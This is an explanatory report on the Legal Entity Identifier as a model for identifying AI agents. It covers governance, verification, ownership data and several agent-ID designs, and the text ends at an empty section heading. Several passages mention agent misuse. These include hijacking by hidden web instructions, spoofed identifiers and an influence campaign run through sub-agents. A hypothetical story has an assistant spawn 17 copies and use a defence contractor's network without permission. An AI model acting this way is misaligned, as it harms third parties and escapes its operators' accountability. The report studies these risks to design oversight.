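# Identifiers for AI Agents: Lessons from the Legal Entity Identifier

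## The Legal Entity Identifier and the proposal for agent identifiers

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a global 20-character code that identifies one legal entity, such as a company, fund or public body, and links to a public record about it. Financial regulators created it after the 2008 crisis. A non-profit, the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), runs the system. More than 3.1 million codes were active in the second quarter of 2026 (GLEIF, 2026).

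Researchers, standards bodies and firms now propose similar identifiers for AI agents. An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a task by taking actions such as sending messages, running code and paying for things. When one of these actions goes wrong, someone affected by it may need to find out who is responsible, and often there is no standard way to do so. The LEI is a natural precedent because it is a working global scheme that lets people look up unfamiliar organisations they are dealing with.

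### Lehman Brothers and the missing code

Lehman Brothers, a US investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. To work out how much they stood to lose, banks that had traded with it had to know which Lehman company was the other party to each contract. The group had 2,985 legal entities in about 50 countries, some regulated and some not, according to a report from the Bank for International Settlements. Its lines of business did not always follow the boundaries between these companies, and staff could make a trade in one company and book it in another.

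According to Fleming and Sarkar's *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers*, Lehman had more than 900,000 derivatives contracts, and its creditors claimed about $1.2 trillion. How much a counterparty recovered depended heavily on which Lehman company had signed the contract. Creditors of three Lehman derivatives companies recovered everything they claimed, while many of the group's other derivatives counterparties took substantial losses.

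Even the number of companies varies by source. Fleming and Sarkar count 209 registered subsidiaries in 21 countries, whereas Money and Banking's *Managing Risk and Complexity* (2017), citing the lead lawyer on the bankruptcy filing, gives as many as 8,000. The counts presumably rest on different definitions, but the gap still gives some idea of the difficulty the firm's counterparties faced.

Morgan Stanley, one of those counterparties, had roughly 3,500 subsidiaries before the crisis. Money and Banking calculates that if each had dealt with each of Lehman's 8,000, there would have been 28 million pairs of companies, and in the worst case every company would have recorded its counterparties under names it had chosen itself. This is an upper bound, since most of those pairs surely never traded. The Financial Stability Board's *A Global Legal Entity Identifier for Financial Markets* (2012)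 gives the example of a single firm, J.P. Morgan, which might appear in records as "Morgan", "JPM" or any of three other spellings. A computer could treat these as five different firms. Banks spent heavily on cleaning up their own data, but it still did not match anyone else's.

If each company has one code and a link to its parent, a computer can add up a bank's exposure to a whole group. But the code does not supply the amounts. Money and Banking points out that a bank must also identify the instrument, meaning exactly what the other side has promised to pay and when.

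### From the G20's request to a Swiss foundation

The problem predates 2008. *Collective Action* (Couillault, Mizuguchi and Reed, 2017) traces it to the failure of the US bank Continental Illinois in 1984. The three led the committee that oversaw the LEI in its first years, so theirs is an insiders' account. Data vendors sold proprietary codes and restricted their use. In the United States, a single firm could have one number from the Federal Reserve, another from a securities regulator and others from tax offices and state registries. In 2001 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) received a request to explore a common business identifier, but the request sat idle for several years, reportedly because nobody had found a suitable body to run the system.

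The Financial Stability Board attributed the failure to incentives. Each firm had reason to promote its own scheme as the common one, and the first firms to adopt any scheme would gain little until many others joined.

Governments broke the deadlock. According to GLEIF's *History of the Global LEI System*, the G20 group of large economies met in Cannes in November 2011 and called on the Financial Stability Board to recommend how a global identifier should work and who should govern it. The Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, delivered 35 recommendations on 8 June 2012, nine days after ISO published a standard for the code itself. G20 leaders endorsed them at Los Cabos the same month.

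A committee of regulators then held its first meeting in Toronto in January 2013. It had little time, because American and European rules on reporting derivatives were about to take effect and each side needed to know that the other would accept its codes. Couillault and colleagues describe a meeting in Mexico City in June 2013 at which the formal talks stalled until the chair called a coffee break and the members settled the matter in private conversation. From that October the authorities recognised codes from three issuers, one American, one French and one German. The Financial Stability Board (2014) completed the system by founding GLEIF, a Swiss non-profit foundation whose directors first met in Zurich on 26 June 2014.

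The finished system has three layers:

- The Regulatory Oversight Committee sits at the top, with more than 65 public authorities and 19 observers from over 50 countries. It sets policy. It rests on a non-binding charter and cannot itself sign contracts or keep a staff.
- GLEIF does the things the committee cannot. It accredits the LEI issuers, monitors whether they keep to the standards, and publishes every code and record in one free database.
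- The LEI issuers deal with the companies. There were 33 of them when the Financial Stability Board's *Thematic Review on Implementation of the Legal Entity Identifier* (2019) appeared, among them business registries, statistical offices and stock exchanges.

Much of this design addresses a concern the Board raised in 2012. If regulators require firms to hold a code, its supplier has a captive market and might overcharge, restrict access or skimp on checking. As a Swiss foundation, GLEIF must serve a stated public purpose that its directors cannot easily change, and the Board, as founder, can appoint and remove those directors. GLEIF may decline to follow the committee's recommendations, but it must say so publicly. As a last resort, which insiders called the "nuclear option", the committee can withdraw its recognition, and GLEIF would then have to hand its infrastructure and intellectual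 property to a successor. Any body that issued agent IDs under a legal requirement would also have a captive market, which would raise the same question of who could replace it.

Four characters of an LEI show which issuer assigned it and two are check digits, but information about the company itself is in a linked record. The "who is who" part of the record gives the company's official name, the addresses of its headquarters and legal formation, and its entry in a business registry, where there is one. The "who owns whom" part names its direct and ultimate parents, where a parent is a company whose consolidated accounts include the entity. For a bank with Lehman contracts, the first part would have identified which Lehman company had signed each contract, and the second would have shown where that company sat in the group. The ownership part came later, and the oversight committee issued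 guidance on it only in 2016.

Besides worldwide use, the designers cared most that the code be unique and persistent. Each entity has only one code, which stays the same when the company restructures. The company itself applies for the code and is responsible for the accuracy of its record. The issuer checks the details against reliable sources, such as a business registry, before publishing them, and the company confirms them at least once a year.

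### Agents and the parties around them

According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), agents deal directly with the outside world, such as a flight-booking site, while chatbots deal only with their users. Agents can also work from incomplete instructions, unlike ordinary software. Both traits can cause trouble.

Suppose a restaurant chain runs a purchasing agent, and a kitchen manager tells it to "reorder the usual flour". The agent finds two mills with nearly the same name and buys two tonnes from the wrong one, which ships the flour. The restaurant chain is the operator because it deployed the agent and controls its instructions and tools. The kitchen manager is the user. The company that hosts the underlying AI model is the model provider, and it keeps account records of the agent's calls to the model. The mill that shipped the flour is the affected third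 party. It never chose to deal with an agent and may not know that it dealt with one. The user and operator may be the same person when the agent is a private person's shopping assistant.

None of them sees everything. The mill sees an order form, a payment and a delivery address. The model provider sees the model's inputs and outputs, but it may not know which mill was "the usual" one. Similarly, *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) says that deployers can in principle see all of an agent's inputs and outputs, while a website or other outside service sees only the part that concerns it. A "deployer" in the paper may serve either a finished agent or a bare model, so the term covers both operators and model providers. The paper adds two other parties, the developers who build the system and the compute provider whose hardware it runs on.

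The flour is an easy case because the seller can identify the restaurant from the delivery address. If the agent had bought a software licence using an account with a throwaway email address, the seller would have had much less information to identify the buyer.

### What the researchers proposed

The proposals for agent identifiers go back to a series of papers whose first author is Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI. *Visibility into AI Agents* introduced agent identifiers as one of three measures, alongside real-time monitoring and activity logs. In that paper, an agent identifier indicates whether an AI agent took part in an interaction and, if so, which one. Designers must decide which outputs carry the identifier (perhaps purchases but not idle web searches), who can see it (for a payment, this could be the bank, the seller or both), and how specific it is. An identifier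 that points to a particular agent is much more informative than one that shows only that some agent was involved.

The identifier could also link to an "agent card" with details of the underlying system, the particular agent, and the people and firms behind it. In a hypothetical example from Chan and colleagues, third parties report an agent that is running a financial scam. A regulator matches the identifier on the agent's transactions to a card, which shows which deployer to ask to investigate the agent or shut it down. Chan and colleagues do not call for immediate adoption, largely because cards and logs about agents may amount to surveillance of the people who use them.

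*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) specifies more exactly what the identifier refers to. It assigns the ID to an instance, defined by a user and a history of interaction; the standard case is one continuous chat session. The ID contains a unique string and a set of attributes, such as test results, past incidents or the deployer's name. The paper compares it to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one aircraft and leads to its maintenance history.

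They argue that existing markers do not do this job. A user account separates the activity of different users but not the several instances that one user may be running. An access token works with a single service and cannot link an agent's conduct across services. A name typed into a request is not proof of identity, because anyone can copy it. Still, they recommend only limited experiments, especially where agents move money or contact real people. They also want services to keep admitting instances without IDs, perhaps with a cap on how much these can do.

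*Infrastructure for AI Agents* then divided the field into three parts, and most later discussion can be sorted by them:

| Part | What it does | In the flour order |
|---|---|---|
| Identity binding | Confirms a legal identity and links it to an agent or its actions | Connects the order to the restaurant chain |
| Certification | Makes, checks and withdraws claims about an agent | Vouches that purchases above a set sum need a manager's approval |
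| Agent ID | Identifies one running instance and holds information about it | Tells this run apart from others the chain started that morning |

Identity binding is the part of the proposal closest to the LEI. "AI agents are not legal entities," Chan and colleagues write, so existing institutions need a legal person to whom they can tie an agent's conduct, much as licence plates and registries tie cars to drivers. They stress that an identity can be bound to an agent without being made public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when, say, a court asks. LEI records, by contrast, are open to everyone.

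These are designs, and much of the argument for them relies on analogies with cars, aircraft and websites. The analogies make it plausible that identifiers would help, but they cannot show how many operators would use identifiers or how well the identifiers would resist deliberate cheating.

### Four questions inside one word

Debates about agent "identity" often conflate four questions: which agent this is, who operates it, what it may do, and who performed a particular act. Suppose the restaurant's purchasing agent carries a valid agent ID, a verified link to the restaurant chain, and a certificate that allows purchases up to €5,000. These credentials answer the first three questions but do not establish who ordered the flour. Somebody may have copied the ID and attached it to their own agent, an attack that *IDs for AI Systems* calls instance spoofing. A web page with hidden instructions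 may have hijacked the real agent. Or the real agent may have handed the task to a second agent, which placed the order without an ID.

Conversely, an investigator with good logs may be able to show exactly which instance placed an order without knowing who runs that instance.

In *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity*, GLEIF's chief executive, Kech (2026), similarly distinguishes between which organisation stands behind an agent, who in that organisation authorised it, and whether a given action fell within its authority. He proposes using the LEI to identify the organisation and the verifiable LEI, a set of digitally signed credentials, to establish the authority. GLEIF has an obvious interest in this proposal, but Kech is right that even perfect techniques for recognising an AI model would not reveal who is accountable for what it does.

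The LEI shows only who an organisation is and who owns it. At Lehman, a trade made in one company could end up on the books of another, and even an accurate register of companies would not have shown which company a given trade belonged to. Regulators get that information from trade reports, which use LEIs to identify the parties. For agents, the nearest counterpart to a trade report is an activity log. *Visibility into AI Agents* proposed logs alongside identifiers, partly so that investigators could attribute an act after an incident.

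### Where companies and agents differ

One weakness of the comparison is that governments register companies, but nobody keeps a registry of agents. An LEI issuer can usually look up an applicant in a public registry, so the LEI adds a global code to an existing government record. A scheme for agent IDs would have to create the basic record as well as the code.

A company can also own property, sign contracts and be sued. An agent can do none of these. Chan and colleagues note that some scholars would give legal rights to sufficiently capable agents in future, but for now a mill cannot recover the cost of a wasted delivery from the agent that ordered it. An LEI only has to identify the company, because the company can pay. An agent ID would also have to identify a person or company from whom the mill could recover the money.

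Companies change slowly enough that a yearly check of the record makes sense, but an agent instance may last only a few minutes. Under the definition in *IDs for AI Systems*, even asking a chatbot to regenerate its reply creates a new instance. An agent can also call copies of itself or set up other agents to do part of its work, and Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no methods existed for determining when an agent has done so. An operator that started 10,000 instances a day would need more identifiers within a year than there are active LEIs.

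Some agents have no deployer either. When a user downloads a model and runs it on a home computer, no company holds an account record of what the agent does. Compute providers might notice very large deployments on rented machines, but they would not notice one agent on a private computer.

The comparison with the LEI is much stronger for operators than for agents. The restaurant chain is an ordinary company with a registry entry, an address and perhaps an LEI already, and a code for it would work in the flour case exactly as it does in a derivatives trade. The LEI offers no precedent for linking that company to the short-lived piece of running software that picked the wrong mill.

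## What an identifier points to: companies, owners and agents

The restaurant chain that bought flour from the wrong mill could get an LEI for itself today, but not for its purchasing agent. ISO's *Financial services — Legal entity identifier (LEI)* (2019), the standard that defines the code, restricts it to a "legal person or structure" organised under the laws of some jurisdiction. Companies, partnerships, trusts, funds, public bodies and sole traders qualify, but private individuals and software do not.

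### How a company gets its code

An application for the restaurant chain's code must come from the chain or from someone with its explicit permission. The Financial Stability Board calls this self-registration. It lowers the risk that two people will obtain separate codes for the same company.

The chain can use any issuer that GLEIF has accredited for its country, even one based abroad. According to GLEIF's *Get an LEI/vLEI*, the chain can also go through a registration agent, an intermediary that helps companies apply. NordLEI, an issuer, asks for the company's legal name, registration number, legal form, addresses, signatory and parent company, if it has one. Many of these fields fill in automatically if the company is in a public registry. If the company is new, or the registry lacks a detail, NordLEI may ask for documents.

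The issuer then checks each entry, usually against a business registry, though the Regulatory Oversight Committee also accepts private legal documents. The issuer publishes the code and the record only after this check.

The company keeps its code if it moves to another issuer, and nobody may reuse the code after the company ceases to exist. Duplicates occur but are rare. GLEIF's *Global LEI Data Quality Report* (2026) counted 6,338 marked duplicates among 3.2 million records in February 2026.

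### What the 20 characters show

A Legal Entity Identifier consists of the issuer's four-character prefix, two zeros, 12 characters for the company and two check digits. The code does not show the company's country, industry or owner.

The check digits catch typing errors. Take the invented code 999900FLOUR0000001, which has 18 characters and still needs its last two. The calculation has three steps:

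1. Replace each letter with a number, counting from A = 10 to Z = 35. FLOUR becomes 15 21 24 30 27, and the whole code becomes 99990015212430270000001.
2. Add two zeros at the end and divide by 97. The remainder is 56.
3. Subtract the remainder from 98. The answer, 42, gives the check digits, so the full code is 999900FLOUR000000142.

A computer tests a finished code by converting all 20 characters to digits in the same way and dividing by 97. The remainder must be 1. If a clerk types FLUOR instead of FLOUR, the remainder is 61 and the computer rejects the code. About one random error in 97 would get through.

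The invented code passes this test even though no issuer has assigned it. Anybody can do the arithmetic, and ISO says only that the digits verify that a code is "properly formed". A bank has to look the code up in GLEIF's database to find out whether it belongs to a company. An agent ID would have the same limitation, because a string in the right format would not be evidence that the agent existed or that anyone had registered it.

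### How much of the record is verified

GLEIF calls confirming a record against an independent source "corroboration". The basic part of a record, which gives the company's name and addresses, is fully corroborated when authoritative public sources are enough to confirm what the company said. By the second quarter of 2026, 87.9% of records met this standard, according to GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026).

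The other 12.1%, or about 400,000 records, rely wholly or partly on information the company supplied. Some belong to funds and trusts that do not have to file with a local register, so the issuer has no public source to check them against.

GLEIF also publishes a data quality score, which was 99.99 in February 2026, when 87.64% of records were fully corroborated. The score is based on 193 checks for things such as completeness and consistency, and a record can pass them even if nobody outside the company has confirmed its contents. The corroboration figure is therefore the better guide to how far a stranger can rely on the data.

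Third parties can also challenge a record they believe is wrong. In the same month, issuers closed 4,795 challenges, about two-thirds of which led to an update.

Even full corroboration shows only that two records agree. If a company's founders gave the business registry a false address and the registry accepted it, the LEI record would repeat the address and count as corroborated.

### Who owns whom

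GLEIF began collecting data on parent companies in May 2017. Two years later, the Financial Stability Board found that the parent had no LEI in 56% of ultimate-parent relationships. In those cases, no code linked the subsidiary to a record for the company at the top of its group.

GLEIF's figures for the second quarter of 2026 show what entities reported about their direct parents:

| Answer | Share of entities |
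|---|---|
| Has a direct parent with an LEI | 4% |
| Has a direct parent without an LEI | 4% |
| Has no direct parent under the accounting definition | 89% |
| Information is not public | 3% |

The answers about ultimate parents were almost identical. About half of the entities that report a parent still have one without an LEI, little better than in 2019. GLEIF's statement that 99% of LEI holders have reported parent information is accurate, but the figure includes holders that answered "no parent" or "not public".

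Only a company that consolidates an entity's accounts counts as its parent, so the 89% does not mean that most companies are hiding something. A family that owns a bakery does not prepare consolidated accounts, so the bakery has no parent in this sense. In 2019, control by individuals was a common reason for having no parent in India (54% of LEIs) and Italy (39%). In the Netherlands and Spain, most holders said that their controlling parent did not have to consolidate them, as can happen with investment funds. A listed company with many small shareholders may have no controlling parent.

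Some of the gaps are deliberate. In Australia and Brazil, about a third of the missing ultimate parents were missing because a parent refused or failed to consent. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, told the Board that such opt-outs were the biggest obstacle to better ownership data.

The existing links are also less well corroborated than the basic records. When a direct parent has an LEI, issuers have fully corroborated only 51.2% of the links, and 42.6% rely entirely on what the entity reported.

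As a result, a valid LEI can lead to a shell company, one with no real business or assets. Suppose a fraudster sets up a company, Golden Sheaf Trading, registers it properly and applies for an LEI. The issuer finds the name and address in the business registry, so the record is fully corroborated. Golden Sheaf reports that it has no parent, which is true, because its owner is a person. Every field is accurate, but a supplier that Golden Sheaf has cheated learns little more from the record than a registered address. The fraudster could also own Golden Sheaf through a holding company without an LEI, and the LEI records would not trace ownership beyond that company.

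In 2019 the Financial Stability Board asked the system's overseers to consider adding beneficial owners, the individuals who control a company. British and American authorities also said data on control would be more useful to them than data on accounting consolidation, but acknowledged it would be hard to collect. GLEIF's 2026 figures still use the accounting definition.

The ownership data works much better for large financial groups, which were the original concern. By 2019 Citi, a US bank, had recorded about 700 LEIs covering every company in its consolidated structure and had a process for keeping them up to date. Its counterparties can trace any of these companies to the top of the group. But an operator that wanted to escape responsibility for its agents would probably set up something like Golden Sheaf.

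### What counts as one agent

In law, a company remains the same company when its staff, offices and products change, but agents have no similar rule. *Agentic AI in Payments* (Griffin, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent's identity could depend on its model, the logic that directs it, the tools it can use or the policy it operates under. All of these can change. GLEIF published the paper but has not adopted it as an official position.

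*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a story set in 2030. An AI assistant offers to speed up a user's home internet connection, and the user accepts. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, which consult another company's model and a cluster of small open-source agents. Three months later, investigators say that the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. By then the small agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the agent logged as approving the connection. Arbel and colleagues ask whether the original assistant and its copies were one agent or 18.

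The restaurant chain would face the same question on an ordinary working day. Suppose it updates the model behind its purchasing agent and then runs 100 copies, one for each of its kitchens. Each copy starts four sub-agents, which check the stock, compare prices, place the order and arrange delivery. The number of identifiers depends on what the chain decides to number:

| What gets an identifier | How many | What a mill could learn from it |
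|---|---|---|
| Model | 2: the old version and the new one | Which AI model was in use, though the model provider's other customers may use it too |
| Software release | 2 if a release includes its model, otherwise 1 | Which version of the chain's program placed the order |
| Deployment | 1 | Which of the chain's systems placed the order, but not which copy |
| Running instance | 500: 100 copies and 400 sub-agents | Which copy or sub-agent placed the order |
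| Task | 100: one for each kitchen | Which kitchen's restocking the order belonged to |

If every sub-agent started four more, there would be 2,100 instances, and the other counts would stay the same.

Each choice suits a different purpose. If the new model turns out to have a dangerous fault, anyone warning others about it needs to identify the model. To stop one copy that is ordering flour every ten minutes, the chain needs to identify the instance. To reconstruct a disputed order, an investigator would want to identify the task, because several sub-agents worked on it.

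In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues attach the identifier to an instance of an AI system, because two instances of the same system can behave differently. For example, one may have received different instructions, or an attacker may have hijacked it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, also by Chan and colleagues, compares agent IDs to the process IDs in a computer's operating system, which make it possible to monitor or restrict one running program without affecting the others.

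*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (Huang et al., 2025) also proposes IDs for instances. Every copy of an agent would get a new ID, as would every run of a short-lived agent, even one that lasts a few seconds. A copy's identity would include a link to the agent it came from. In an example from *IDs for AI Systems*, a user tells one instance to run an influence campaign, and it creates many sub-agents that each target a different person. With such links, an investigator who found one sub-agent could trace it back to the original instance.

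The drawback of numbering instances is that most would have no useful history. An aircraft's tail number can lead to decades of maintenance records, but an agent may exist for only three minutes. *IDs for AI Systems* deals with this by letting an instance's ID include or link to information about the whole system, such as earlier incidents with the same version.

A deployment lasts longer, but its contents change. If the restaurant chain kept the same identifier for its purchasing agent after the model update, earlier safety tests would describe a model no longer in use. Griffin and colleagues suggest keeping the core identifier stable and recording changes separately, along with when each configuration had authority to act.

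An operator can identify more than one of these units. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro, Hardjono and colleagues (2025) distinguish local identifiers, which are unique within one organisation's systems, from global identifiers, which work anywhere on the internet. The restaurant chain could have one global identifier for its purchasing agent and number the 500 instances itself. A mill with a complaint would then quote both the global identifier and the instance number.

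The LEI already divides up numbering in a similar way. Each issuer has its own four-character prefix, so 39 issuers can assign codes without asking one another whether a code is already taken. The 12 characters that identify the company allow nearly five quintillion combinations per prefix, so an LEI-style scheme for agents would not run out of codes. The bottleneck would be checking the records of 500 instances that last only a few hours.

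Local numbers avoid this bottleneck, but the operator assigns them and keeps the log needed to interpret them. In a dispute with the operator, the mill would therefore have to trust the operator's own records.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two aims that lead to different ways of counting. "Thin" identity ties each action of an AI system to a human principal, who may have to answer for it. "Thick" identity separates AI agents by their goals, so that the law can penalize the agent that caused the harm.

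They explain the second aim with a pair of twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two people. But if the twins care only that at least one of them gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes, and the law has to treat them as one. By this reasoning, the restaurant chain's 500 instances would count as one agent if they all pursued the same goals, while two identical copies with conflicting goals would count as two.

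None of the identifiers in the table above measures goals. Arbel and colleagues therefore propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which AI systems would run and identifiable humans would own. An A-corp could own property and be sued, and each of its acts would need a digital certificate to be legally valid. They expect the AI managers to share control only with systems that have the same goals, since any other system might waste or steal the company's money and computing power. They also expect A-corps that shared control with the wrong systems to run out of resources and disappear.

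This is a prediction about how AI systems would respond to incentives, and no A-corp exists to test it. The plan would also need reliable information about the people who own each company, which LEI records lack.

Other legal scholars think that thin identity is the whole task. Arbel and colleagues quote Jack Balkin, who wrote in 2015 that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings. They reply that the responsible person may be bankrupt or out of reach, or may have taken reasonable care and still failed to foresee what the agent would do. Thin identity is enough for the mill that shipped the flour, though, because the purchasing agent has no money and the mill wants to know who will pay for the wasted delivery.

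### Binding an agent to a domain name

Someone else can copy an identifier and use it, whichever unit the operator assigned it to. Most proposals guard against this with a pair of cryptographic keys. The agent signs messages with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The proposals differ in what they connect the key to.

The Agent Name Service (ANS) connects an agent's identifier to an internet domain name. Its *Verifiable identity for AI agents* gives the example ans://v1.0.0.payments.example.com, where v1.0.0 is a version number and payments.example.com is an ordinary domain. Anyone relying on the identifier can check that the registration is current and that the agent holds the right key. Outsiders can also inspect a record of registrations, called a transparency log. The specifications are still drafts.

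If the restaurant chain registered its purchasing agent under its own web domain, a mill that already knew the domain could confirm that the order came from software registered there. If the mill didn't know the domain, the check would show that the agent belonged to it but not who controlled the domain. A fraudster could register a domain that differed from the chain's by one letter, and an agent registered there could pass every check. This is a realistic risk, since the original mistake in the flour order happened because two mills had nearly the same name.

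The example name also has no number to identify each running copy. Unless the chain added one, its 100 copies could all appear under the same name. ANS deals only with identity, so whoever receives an order still has to decide what the agent may do.

### Binding an agent to a key it generates itself

A decentralised identifier, or DID, requires no domain and no registrar. The holder creates a key pair and derives the identifier from the public key. The identifier leads to a document that lists the public key. To test an agent, a relying party sends it a message to sign and checks the signature against the public key in the document.

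In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) build a system for agents on this foundation. They argue that a central registrar is poorly suited to agents, because operators can copy and retire them at machine speed across platforms that do not trust one another.

Their paper also defines an identifier exactly. Within a given setting, such as one trading platform, every agent must have a value for it, and no two agents may have the same value. A *partial identifier* is any other attribute for which at least two agents share a value. One example is a model hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a model's internal numbers. Agents that run the same model have the same hash, so it shows which group an agent belongs to but cannot single out one agent.

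For companies, "Morgan" is a partial identifier and an LEI is a full one. In the restaurant example, the model and release numbers are only partial identifiers for the 500 instances. They could help an investigator narrow the search, but not show which instance had ordered the flour.

A valid signature proves little more than that the signer had the private key. A thief with a stolen key could produce one, and if the chain gave the same key to all 100 copies, the signature would not show which of them had used it. The key also does not show who created it. Ramil and colleagues assume that attackers can register valid identifiers and copy models at negligible cost, so one person could present many agents as if they were independent.

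They therefore add three more kinds of evidence to the DID: the model hash and version, the agent's behaviour over time, and a credential that names its owner. The behavioural check is meant to catch an operator that secretly swaps the model. In their example, an agent's documentation specifies responses in under 200 milliseconds, but over 30 days the agent takes 220, so the system flags the mismatch. They acknowledge that an overloaded computer could also cause the delay, so the flag is a reason to investigate, not proof of tampering. A substitute model that matched the original on every measured quantity would escape the check.

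Ramil and colleagues criticise Huang and colleagues for treating the model hash as a label that an outside issuer vouches for. A compromised issuer could vouch for a swapped model. The criticism is fair, but their own design has a similar gap because it does not use trusted hardware, meaning chips that can attest which software they are running. A relying party sees a signed statement of the hash but cannot directly confirm that the model with that hash produced the answer, so it has to rely mostly on the behavioural check.

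In the paper's examples, the credential that names the owner does so with another DID, labelled "Alice". Unless someone has connected that DID to a legal name, anyone tracing the owner will find only an anonymous key, much as someone looking up an LEI may find only a shell company.

### Binding an agent to a legal entity

In the third option, the restaurant chain, which has an LEI, signs a credential for the agent's key, and the mill follows the signatures back to the chain's public record. Unlike a domain or an anonymous key, that record identifies an organisation that can sign contracts and pay damages.

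It has the opposite weakness to a DID. The mill learns who is responsible but learns nothing about the model, or which of the 100 copies sent the order, unless the credential includes these details. The credential is also only as trustworthy as the company behind it, and Golden Sheaf could issue technically perfect credentials to all of its agents.

An operator could combine the three bindings, using the company's LEI to show who is responsible, a domain to make the agent easy to find, and a separate key to distinguish each instance. This would give the mill and an investigator most of the information they need, though a shell company could do the same.

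### Controlling authority without a fixed identity

Griffin and colleagues doubt that the industry will soon agree on what an agent is. They expect that developing a precise and permanent identity standard could be a "lengthy process", since agents are assemblies of models, tools and data that their makers keep changing. They suggest that, in the meantime, it may be enough to control who directs an agent, what it may do and under whose authority. For payments, they propose a delegation credential that an authorised person in a company would issue to an agent. The agent's own identifier would sit under that person's, linking the two from the start.

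This proposal, like Kech's, would give the LEI a central role. Griffin and colleagues cite a different approach, in a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft would give agents their own identities and credentials, separate from those of users and devices.

For the flour order, GLEIF's approach seems sufficient. The mill needs to know that the restaurant chain exists and that it authorised the agent to buy flour, but not what makes the agent the same agent from one day to the next.

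The approach is weaker when something goes wrong inside the operator's own systems. Suppose a web page with hidden instructions hijacks one of the 100 copies. That copy has the same authority as the other 99, and its orders look just as valid. To find and stop it without shutting down the rest, the chain needs to tell the copies apart. A local number for each copy in the chain's logs would be enough, without a worldwide identity standard.

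Griffin and colleagues also leave two technical questions open. One is how to show, at the moment of a purchase, that the agent is still running in the configuration the company authorised. The other is whether an agent may pass its authority on to sub-agents or whether each sub-agent needs its own credential. If the restaurant chain authorises each copy separately, it has to issue 100 credentials if agents may pass on their authority and 500 if they may not.

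## Legal requirements, fees and coverage

An identifier would help the flour mill only if the restaurant chain had obtained one for its purchasing agent. The chain might not do so voluntarily, since most companies seem to have obtained an LEI only when a regulator, or a bank following a regulator's orders, required one.

### Required, requested and optional

In 2019 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) sorted the financial rules that mention the LEI by how much they demand of a firm:

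- A *required* LEI is a condition of the transaction, so a firm without one cannot go ahead.
- A *requested* LEI goes into the report only if the firm already has one.
- An *optional* LEI can stay out of the report even if the firm has one.

The Board's members had published 101 such rules, and 49 of them required some or all of the firms they covered to have an LEI. The European Union and the United States had each adopted more than 20 rules. Argentina, Australia, Brazil, China, Japan and Korea had no rules that required firms to get an LEI.

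Regulators who chose milder requirements often wanted to spare small firms. Two US bank regulators pointed to the country's nearly 5,000 small community banks, while the Federal Reserve already had its own, more comprehensive identifier. Mexican and British authorities thought a mandate might be necessary to raise coverage.

The count of 49 probably understates the pressure on firms. Australia's rule on derivatives reports accepted any of three global identifiers, so the Board classed it as a request. But a firm with none of the three had to get one, and the Australian authorities said that in practice it would get an LEI. Some firms also faced foreign requirements, and Argentina told the Board that its relevant companies were getting LEIs anyway when another country's rules required them.

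The timing of registrations also suggests that legal requirements led to most of them. The number of LEIs rose markedly when the EU began to require them in derivatives reports in 2014, and again around January 2018, when its securities rules introduced the "no LEI, no trade" requirement.

### Coverage by value and by number

By 2019 the LEI covered almost all of the money in some markets but only a small minority of companies. The Board's figures vary enormously with what one counts:

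| What the figure counts | Share with an LEI |
|---|---|
| Over-the-counter derivatives, by value of outstanding trades | Close to 100% in most member jurisdictions |
| Shares and bonds, by value | About 78% on average |
| Bank loans in nine EU countries, by amount owed | 48% |
| Borrowers in the same loan data, by number | 7% |
| All eligible entities in Canada, the EU and the US, by number | 2% to 7% |

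Over-the-counter derivatives are contracts made directly between two parties, without an exchange. The near-100% figure is for the party that reports the trade. Coverage of the other party was lower in a few countries, and below half in Mexico.

Coverage can be much higher by value than by number. In the preliminary loan data, the 7% of borrowers with an LEI owed 48% of the money, or about 12 times as much per borrower as those without one.

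Regulators had concentrated on derivatives and securities, where a few large firms do much of the business. European investment funds that trade credit default swaps, a kind of insurance against a borrower's default, rely mainly on 13 dealers, so 13 codes are enough to identify one side of most of those trades. A business such as a bakery that has never issued a bond or bought a derivative falls outside nearly all of the rules.

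Even among ordinary employers, larger firms were more likely to have an LEI. In Spain, 77% of firms with more than 250 employees had one, compared with 56% of medium-sized firms. In Italy the shares were 40% and 27%. Coverage also varied by region. One large international bank told the Board that 69% of its European customers had an LEI, but only 29% of its American customers and 4% of those in Asia and the Pacific.

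Coverage by value is the better measure for the LEI's original purpose, because a bank's collapse spreads to other firms through large debts. The mill, however, wants to identify any stranger who places an order, so it should care about the share of companies that have a code.

### Growth since 2019

The number of active LEIs grew from nearly 1.4 million in 2019 to more than 2.6 million in September 2024, according to the FSB's *Implementation of the Legal Entity Identifier* (2024). About 1.5 million of the 2.6 million were up to date. Europe added the most codes, roughly 700,000, but Asia's total grew fastest, from 66,000 to 377,000. The FSB attributes most of this growth to China, which adopted a strategy in 2020 that made the LEI mandatory in its financial sector.

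Kech (2026), in *The LEI in Numbers*, put the total number of LEIs at over 3.1 million by the middle of 2026, with 92,000 organisations joining in three months. Most of the countries he lists as having fast LEI growth had new rules. For example, an EU law on how financial firms cope with technology failures drove the growth in Latvia and Lithuania. Brazil is a partial exception because its central bank was still preparing its rules while local issuers marketed the LEI.

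The 3.1 million LEIs cover a small share of the world's companies. According to GLEIF's *Annual Report 2025*, the Chinese business information platform Qichacha has a database of over 500 million legal entities. If that were a fair count of the world's companies, about one in 160 would have an LEI. This estimate is rough, because GLEIF does not explain which countries the database covers or whether it includes companies that have closed. But even if there were only a tenth as many companies, about 6% would have an LEI.

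### India's loan rule

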